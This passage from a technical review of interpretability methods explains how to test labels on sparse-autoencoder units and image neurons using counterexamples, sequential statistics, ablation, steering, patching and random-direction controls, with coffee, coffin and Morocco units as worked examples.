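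Researchers have not agreed on a reasoning unit to use as the control, but a well-tested unit for something else would still be useful. For instance, Gemini could try to refute the label on Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script unit without being told that it is the control. Researchers could also use synthetic tasks, where they can build in the right answer. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* used such a task to try out a method for checking SAE units.

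### Why an SAE might prefer cues to reasoning

Ma and colleagues offer a theory of why SAE units might track phrases that accompany reasoning. They write the activations for a passage of reasoning as

h = a v + b g,

where v is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The rest of the reasoning, which varies from passage to passage, is a random vector g spread evenly over m other directions, and b sets its size. The SAE then has to balance accuracy against the number and size of its active units by minimizing

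‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ|z|.

The columns of W are the directions, z lists the activations of the SAE's units, and λ is the penalty on activity. If the directions are perpendicular, the best solution shrinks every coordinate of h by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero.

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4. The cue has its whole strength in one direction, so it shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. If the reasoning is spread over 100 directions, its typical size in each is only 0.1, and most of these values fall below the cutoff of 0.2. On average, just 1.2% of its squared length survives. If it were spread over four directions, about half would survive. In general, the surviving share is at most

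√(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√m / (2b),

so it falls very quickly as the number of directions grows. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of active units.

The mathematics assumes, but does not prove, that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If all reasoning shared a strong direction, the SAE would retain it as easily as it retains the cue. The mathematical model also starts with a perfect set of directions and leaves out how an SAE learns them. Ma and colleagues call the model intentionally simplified and use it only to motivate their experiments.

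They also limit what can be concluded from those experiments. A unit could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, and would then fail tests designed for a pure reasoning unit. The network could also spread information about reasoning over many units, or represent it nonlinearly. The study is therefore evidence against labelling these individual units "reasoning", but leaves open whether the models represent reasoning in some other way. The short passages are another limitation, because a 64-token extract may contain little more than the opening of an argument.

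A small steering experiment by Ma and colleagues adds little evidence. They amplified three units in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time and each at a single strength. Without steering, the model solved 8 of 30 competition maths problems and scored 37.9% on GPQA, a science test. With steering, it solved 6, 3 and 8 of the problems and scored 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% on GPQA. The abstract describes these as "minimal changes", but two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention probably disrupted the model's answers.

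By contrast, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) report in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* that amplifying reasoning-related units raised benchmark performance by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer. Neither result settles what the units detect. A unit that detects the word "wait" could lead a model to check its work more often without representing checking. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise notes that such units can change a model's reasoning, but that tests with inserted cues and paraphrases can still cast doubt on their labels.

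### Images generated from the label

For image networks, a researcher can have a generator draw what the label describes. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* does this in a method called SIEVE, which focuses on neurons in a network's second-to-last layer:

1. Keep neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times their median, and collect the 20 images that activate each one most.
2. Crop the most active part of each image, sort the crops into clusters, and have a model that compares images with text choose two labels for each cluster from a fixed list.
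3. Give each label to an image generator, and measure how often the neuron responds to the results.

The activation rate is the share of generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the images in the original dataset. For neuron 162 in a ResNet-18, the top images suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat. Both labels fitted the top-activating examples, and the difference between them appeared only with the generated images.

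Images of beards pass the threshold 26% of the time, compared with about 1% for ordinary images. The neuron may respond weakly to beards, or the generator may draw some of them with dense curls. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing straight beards with curly ones.

On a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had a mean activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method, and 45–51% for most of the others. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring. SIEVE discards every label that scores below the initial average and then recalculates the average, which is bound to raise it. Without that step, SIEVE scored 72.87%. This is a fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect, although SIEVE also leaves out neurons that lack a clear preference.

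A low activation rate can also come from the image generator rather than a wrong label. On a network trained on satellite photographs, SIEVE's rate was 75.45%, compared with 84.40% on a network trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial views, so the neurons may have failed to respond even when the labels were right.

SIEVE generates only images that should have the property, so its check is a positive test and can't reveal that a label is too narrow. A neuron that responds to every kind of animal fur would also score well on the label "curly dense coat". The generator can also add correlates of the property, so an image of a cup of coffee may well include a café table.

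A researcher could use the same tools to produce the missing tests. For the coat neuron, they could generate images of dogs with short, straight coats and images of curly things other than dogs, such as wigs or wood shavings. If the neuron responds to the straight-haired dogs as often as to the curly ones, the label is too narrow.

### How many counterexamples should change a label

One valid counterexample refutes the claim that a unit fires on coffee and nothing else. But almost no unit is that precise, so rejecting a label after one error would mean rejecting nearly every label. A better rule is to reject the label only if the unit's error rate exceeds a set acceptable level.

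Suppose a researcher accepts errors on up to 10% of deliberately difficult texts. They list the most plausible correlates of coffee, such as cafés, breakfast, tea and the word "coffee" itself, and choose the activation level that counts as firing. For each correlate, someone who hasn't seen the unit's activations writes 30 texts with the correlate but without coffee, and 30 with coffee but without the correlate. Two other people check that the texts fit the descriptions before anyone runs them through the network.

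If the true error rate is 10%, a unit will make seven or more errors in a set of 30 only 2.6% of the time, so seven errors are a good reason to doubt the label. But four correlates give eight sets, and there is a 19% chance that at least one of them will reach seven by luck. When a set does, the researcher should write 30 new texts of the same kind and change the label only if the unit makes at least seven errors again. This lowers the chance of a false rejection to about 0.5%, while a unit with a true error rate of 30% will still reach seven errors both times in about 71% of cases.

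The kind of error determines how the label should change.

| Café texts without coffee | Coffee texts without cafés | What to do with the label "coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| The unit stays silent | The unit fires | Keep it |
| The unit fires | The unit fires | Add cafés, and check whether the unit is polysemantic |
| The unit stays silent | The unit stays silent | Narrow it to coffee in cafés |
| The unit fires | The unit stays silent | Replace it with "cafés" |

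The revised label then needs to be tested on new texts. The researcher should also run the same procedure on a unit whose label is known to be correct, and distrust the texts if that label fails too.

Counterexamples from an open-ended search, such as Gemini's, are most useful for suggesting a correlate that nobody had listed, which the researcher can then test on a fixed set of 30 new texts. Three errors in 50 attempts show that a unit can fail, but this 6% error rate is within the 10% that the researcher had agreed to accept.

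Researchers who want to stop as soon as the answer is clear can keep a running score. It starts at 1, and the researcher multiplies it by 5 after each error and by 5/9 after each correct response. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks it. Five errors in ten texts would bring the score to about 165.

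Khera uses tests of this general type to decide which SAE units pass a check based on ablation. The simple score assumes that the texts don't get harder as the test goes on, but someone determined to refute the label will try to make them harder. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the same problem for experiments that intervene on a network, by reweighting the results when researchers steer their tests towards suspected failures.

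## Testing the label by intervening on the unit

Counterexamples can show that a unit responds to coffee and not to cafés, but they can't show that the network uses this information. To test that, a researcher has to change the unit's value and measure the effect on the output.

### What each intervention tests

Ablation sets a unit's activation to zero. Patching replaces it with the value from another input. Steering pushes the layer's activations along the unit's output direction:

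h′ = h + c w.

Here h is the list of activations in the layer, w is the unit's output direction scaled to length 1, and c is the strength of the push. For an SAE unit, w is the direction that the SAE's second layer adds when the unit fires. If h is (3, 1), w is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 5, then h′ = h + cw = (6, 5). A negative c suppresses the unit.

| Intervention | What it tests for a coffee unit | Main weakness |
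|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Whether predictions about coffee depend on the unit | Other units may take over its work |
| Steering | Whether the unit's direction can make the model write about coffee | The push skips the steps that normally activate the unit |
| Patching | Whether the value from a coffee text makes the model act as if it had read that text | The direction may carry more than the labelled property |

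*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the weaknesses of ablation and steering, and limits any conclusion to the conditions tested. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) adds a useful third requirement, specificity, to necessity and sufficiency. An effect is specific only if intervening on matched random units doesn't also produce it.

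None of these tests shows what makes the unit fire. For example, a unit might fire on "a cup of" and make "coffee" more likely as the next word. Steering with the unit would make the model write "coffee", although the unit's top examples might not contain that word.

### Coffee, coffins and exposure

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt checked the inputs and outputs of individual units. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with 32,768 units for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had written the labels.

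A unit in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" did well. It fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, although it missed some specialist words such as "ristretto". The researchers also wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee. Examples from the lowest level to the highest were sentences about quantum fluctuations, people chatting in bistros, a macchiato, and a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. The maximum and average activation rose with each level. The last rise is odd evidence of specificity, since a macchiato is also coffee and a perfect coffee unit would fire on either drink.

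Steering had the effects expected from the label. The model normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but at strength 2 it completed it with coffee. When prompted for a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil, the model normally answered "100% Arabica coffee", but at strength −2 it answered "100% natural" and continued with a passage about protein and weight loss.

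A unit in layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee", but it fired on both "coffee" and "coffin". The researchers suppressed it at strength −20 and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model wrote "casket" instead of its usual "coffin". This effect was consistent with the words the unit fired on, and neither fit the label.

A third unit supposedly detected "exposure to hazards or influential experiences". When the researchers suppressed it, advice on chemical experiments no longer mentioned protective glasses, which fits the label. But the unit also fired on exposure in photography. Suppressing it made a sentence about camera settings refer to their effect on the "way a picture looks" instead of on the exposure. The word "exposure" describes this unit better than its label does.

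Results also depended on strength and layer. A tennis unit changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. A unit for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8, and the grammar started to fail at 8. A pigeon unit made the model name the American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and usually did little in late ones.

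Ronge and colleagues present these cases as examples, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. They also printed only one continuation for each setting, and its words were sampled partly at random. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this, because a small disturbance can change one word and then all the words after it. Steering along a random direction might also have turned baseball into soccer. The same objection applies to the successes, including the change from a margarita to coffee.

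### Prompts on which two labels disagree

The prompt "My favorite drink is" suits the label "coffee" because coffee is already a plausible answer. Steering on this prompt is therefore another positive test, so it can't show that the label is too narrow.

Another unit in the study was labeled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts". It also fired on words such as "morsel" and "morals", so a rival label is "words containing *mor*". Steering the unit changed the model's example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, but both labels predict that change, so it doesn't favor either. Only the rival label predicts a change on the prompt "My day starts", which the steered model continued with "in the morning" instead of "with a cup of coffee".

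This prompt was a better choice, but "in the morning" is an ordinary way to continue it, and the researchers used a steering strength of 15 instead of 10. It would be more convincing to measure how much steering raises the probability of "morning" and compare that rise with the effect of steering in random directions.

For a coffee unit, the researcher could write down predictions for several rival labels before suppressing it.

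| Prompt | If the unit represents coffee | If it represents words starting with "coff" | If it represents cafés |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With breakfast she drank a cup of" | "Coffee" becomes less likely | "Coffee" becomes less likely | Little change |
| "The mourners carried the" | Little change | "Coffin" becomes less likely | Little change |
| "In Paris they sat outside a" | Little change | Little change | "Café" becomes less likely |

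Each label predicts a different pattern across the three prompts. A researcher who used only the breakfast prompt would rule out the "cafés" label but couldn't distinguish between the "coffee" and "coff" labels.

### Patching a direction that the network doesn't use

Patching can produce the expected output even when the network normally makes no use of the patched direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this happens. To patch input B with the value from input A along a direction v of length 1, a researcher calculates

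patched h = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v,

where p_A and p_B are the projections of the two inputs' activations onto v.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, a and b. Neuron a is 1 on coffee texts and 0 on others, but nothing later in the network uses it. Neuron b is 0 on all texts, but would make the model write about coffee if its value rose. Patching a alone has no effect on the output, and patching b alone replaces 0 with 0.

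The researcher patches along the diagonal between a and b, v = (0.71, 0.71). The coffee text has activations (1, 0) and a projection of 0.71, while the other text has activations (0, 0) and a projection of 0. The patch therefore adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5) to the other text's activations. The texts differ only in a, but the patch also raises b by 0.5, and the model starts writing about coffee. The diagonal seems to be how the network represents coffee, although b never changes when the network runs normally.

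Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 when it completed sentences like the one about Mary and John. They trained a direction in a block of layer 8 neurons to carry the order of the two names. Earlier work had found that this block mattered little for the task. They then trained another direction for the same purpose in the residual stream, the running total that passes information between layers. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

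| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0% |
| The trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole block didn't reduce the preference, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of it. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the rest of the network, as expected from the example with a and b. They also found such directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that the effect doesn't depend on anything the block has learned.

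Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as reflecting how networks distribute information. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They also criticize a second experiment, on factual knowledge, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which the direction would probably overfit. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring preference because several components often contribute to the same task, so three that each removed half of the preference would together flip the answer.

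The reply's main technical argument uses a toy network from the original paper. On input x, the network's three neurons take the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the third neuron carries the signal. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of that neuron's direction that can't affect the output, only 20% of the patch's effect remained, so the check would reject a correct explanation.

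This figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it and say that this would increase the loss, but in the toy network rescaling restores the whole effect. Rescaling also restores the whole effect for the misleading direction, which mixes the first two neurons and keeps 40% of the effect without rescaling. So the check can't identify the right direction in the toy network, with or without rescaling. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

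Wu and colleagues are therefore right that failing this check doesn't prove a direction is irrelevant. But given the random-weights result, a successful patch is still weak evidence that the network normally uses the direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream and looking for evidence beyond the final output.

An SAE unit could mislead in the same way, because separate weights determine when it fires and what it adds. The risk is probably smaller, since the unit is trained to reconstruct real activations.

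### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose steering a unit labeled "coffee" raises the model's score for "coffee" by 3 on 60 prompts set in cafés and lowers it by 2 on 40 prompts set at campsites. The average change is +1, so the unit seems to promote "coffee". With 20 café prompts and 80 campsite prompts, the average would be −1. The researcher's choice of prompts would determine the sign of the result.

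*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reports many opposite effects of this kind. A steering vector is the average difference between a model's activations on two kinds of answer, such as answers that express a political view and answers that reject it. The researchers tested vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions on two chat models, using seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a line to the model's preference for the intended answer against steering strength. In several datasets, the line sloped down instead of up for almost half of the questions.

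Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "A", and others when it was "B", even though the researchers had randomized the letters when they built the vectors. Much of the variation in many datasets remained unexplained.

These were steering vectors, not SAE units, but an average can hide opposite effects on different prompts for either. Researchers should publish the effect on every prompt and compare groups they defined beforehand, such as prompts with and without a café, because searching afterward for a group in which steering works would give them another chance to confirm the label.

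### Choosing units by their ablation effect

Some researchers rank all the units in an SAE by how much damage ablating each one does, then interpret the highest-ranked ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in many models this ranking mostly selects units that depend on the SAE's random starting point, even though it seems to protect well against expectation by not requiring anyone to judge whether a unit's examples look right.

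The cause is a few extremely large values in the model's activations, which make one direction account for most of the variation (97% in GPT-2). An SAE has to rebuild this dominant component and can do so in many ways. For example, it can rebuild (10, 0) with a single unit that points along (1, 0), or with two units that contribute (5, 5) and (5, −5), whose second numbers cancel. If a researcher ablates one of these two units, the dominant component is halved and the second number changes from 0 to 5 or −5.

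Most of the damage seems to come from this broken cancellation. Delisle and Tan removed only what each of the top 50 units contributed outside the dominant direction, and in four models this still caused 88–100% of the average damage. A large ablation effect therefore doesn't show that the unit represents something important to the model.

In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 units had no match in a second SAE that differed only in its random seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 units picked at random. The problem didn't occur in two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variation (70% and 78%).

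The simplest remedy is to exclude units whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This removes less than 4% of units, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then recur in other SAEs. In GPT-2, the average damage from ablating a top-50 unit fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the apparent importance disappeared. Another remedy is to train the SAE without the dominant component and add it back afterwards.

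Replacing an activation with a typical value is less dependable than setting it to zero. When Delisle and Tan replaced each unit's activation with random draws from its own usual values, only 4% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. When they drew only nonzero values, and replaced activations only where the unit fired, 83% recurred in GPT-2 but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

The corrected rankings also selected more useful units. Delisle and Tan patched five of the top 50 units, aiming to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed but not when another noun did. Excluding the affected units raised the success rate from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2 and to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B. Even the corrected top 50 often lacked units that control this simple behaviour.

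### Controls for an intervention

#### Random directions of equal size

A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes, so the control is to push along random directions at the same layer and on the same prompts, with the strength set to change the activations by the same amount.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used this control on Qwen3-1.7B. They suppressed three units associated with philosophical topics. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car instructions intact, but suppressing all three could replace the content with placeholder text. The larger size of the combined intervention probably doesn't explain this, because random directions that distorted the activations equally produced placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 texts, compared with 7 of 72 for the three units.

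The random directions reduced the variety of words by about a third, so researchers should compare the kind of change as well as its size. Ablating a single coffee unit isn't enough to show that the model doesn't use it. Ronge and colleagues found five units with coffee labels in layer 18 alone, and the other four might compensate.

Scores should count only the effect beyond the controls. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) does this by subtracting the result of its stronger control condition. Suppose 10% of texts mention coffee without steering, 15% with a random direction and 40% with the coffee unit. The unit's score is then 25 percentage points, not 30.

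#### Several strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered a unit whose top examples were statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". If its label is right, raising the unit should produce more of these disclaimers. The model normally gave them in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At strength 500, the model replaced them with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of the answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimers disappeared entirely. A researcher who tested only one strength could have reached a different conclusion about the unit.

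The same steering strength can also be a much larger relative change in one model than in another. The average length of the activations at the steered layer was 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B and 35 in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, so a strength of 10 is less than 1% of the first and 29% of the second. Units within one SAE also need different amounts of steering. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer* that the amount partly depends on how close a unit's output direction is to those of other units. *SAEExplainer* (2026) sets the strength based on how much steering changes the model's predictions overall, which makes comparisons between units fairer.

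Researchers should choose the range of strengths in advance and report all of them. Otherwise they can keep raising the strength until coffee appears.

#### Off-target outputs

Some prompts should be unrelated to the label, since a unit that adds mentions of coffee to every text may also damage arithmetic or remove mentions of coffins. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common automatic detectors, which check for loops and abnormal length, detected no damage in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Someone should therefore also read a random sample of the steered texts without knowing which unit produced them.

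To test a unit labeled "coffee", a researcher could compare it with 30 random directions on 50 prompts, using five intervention strengths and sampling several continuations for each setting. They could use half of the prompts to choose the best strength for the unit and for each random direction, then test on the other half. If the unit had no special connection to coffee, it would beat all 30 random directions only about one time in 31.

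### When inputs and outputs suggest different labels

Even with good controls, steering may not produce what the unit's top examples suggest. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that this is normal. They took 100 random units from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each unit two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the unit's output direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the unit's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to write one of the 20 when the unit is amplified.

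Few units had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers and output scores mainly in the last third, with both low in between.

One early unit fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing a text after the word "primary". This is consistent with the label, because steering a unit that represents the word the model has just read should produce whatever usually follows that word. A later unit had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. This output supports the label "hair", but the unit's top-activating tokens don't.

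A low output score doesn't show that a unit has no effect, because the score covers only the tokens the unit promotes directly. Ronge and colleagues successfully steered the coffee unit, which is in layer 18 of 32. Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores in that part of the network, although in different models. A unit there may act mainly through later layers.

Arad and colleagues found that selecting units with high output scores made steering two to three times as effective. This helps people who want to control a model. But if a researcher selects a unit labelled "coffee" because it steers towards coffee, the same steering result isn't independent evidence for the label.

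| What activates the unit | What intervening does | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Steering produces coffee more than the controls do | The label holds for both inputs and outputs at the tested strengths |
| Coffee | Steering produces words that follow "coffee", such as "beans" | The unit probably represents having just read the word |
| Coffee | Neither steering nor ablation has a clear effect | The label describes only inputs; ablate similar units together before concluding that the model doesn't use it |
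| Phrases such as "a cup of" | Steering produces coffee | Label the inputs and outputs separately |
| Coffee and coffins | Suppression removes both words | Replace the label |
| Coffee | Steering damages the text as much as random directions do | The test is uninformative; repeat it at lower strengths |

Ronge and colleagues suggest putting less weight on what activates a unit and more on the effects of manipulating it. This makes sense for controlling a model's output, but not for monitoring. A tool that uses a unit to flag conversations about coffee will work only if the unit fires on those conversations, whatever effect steering with it has.
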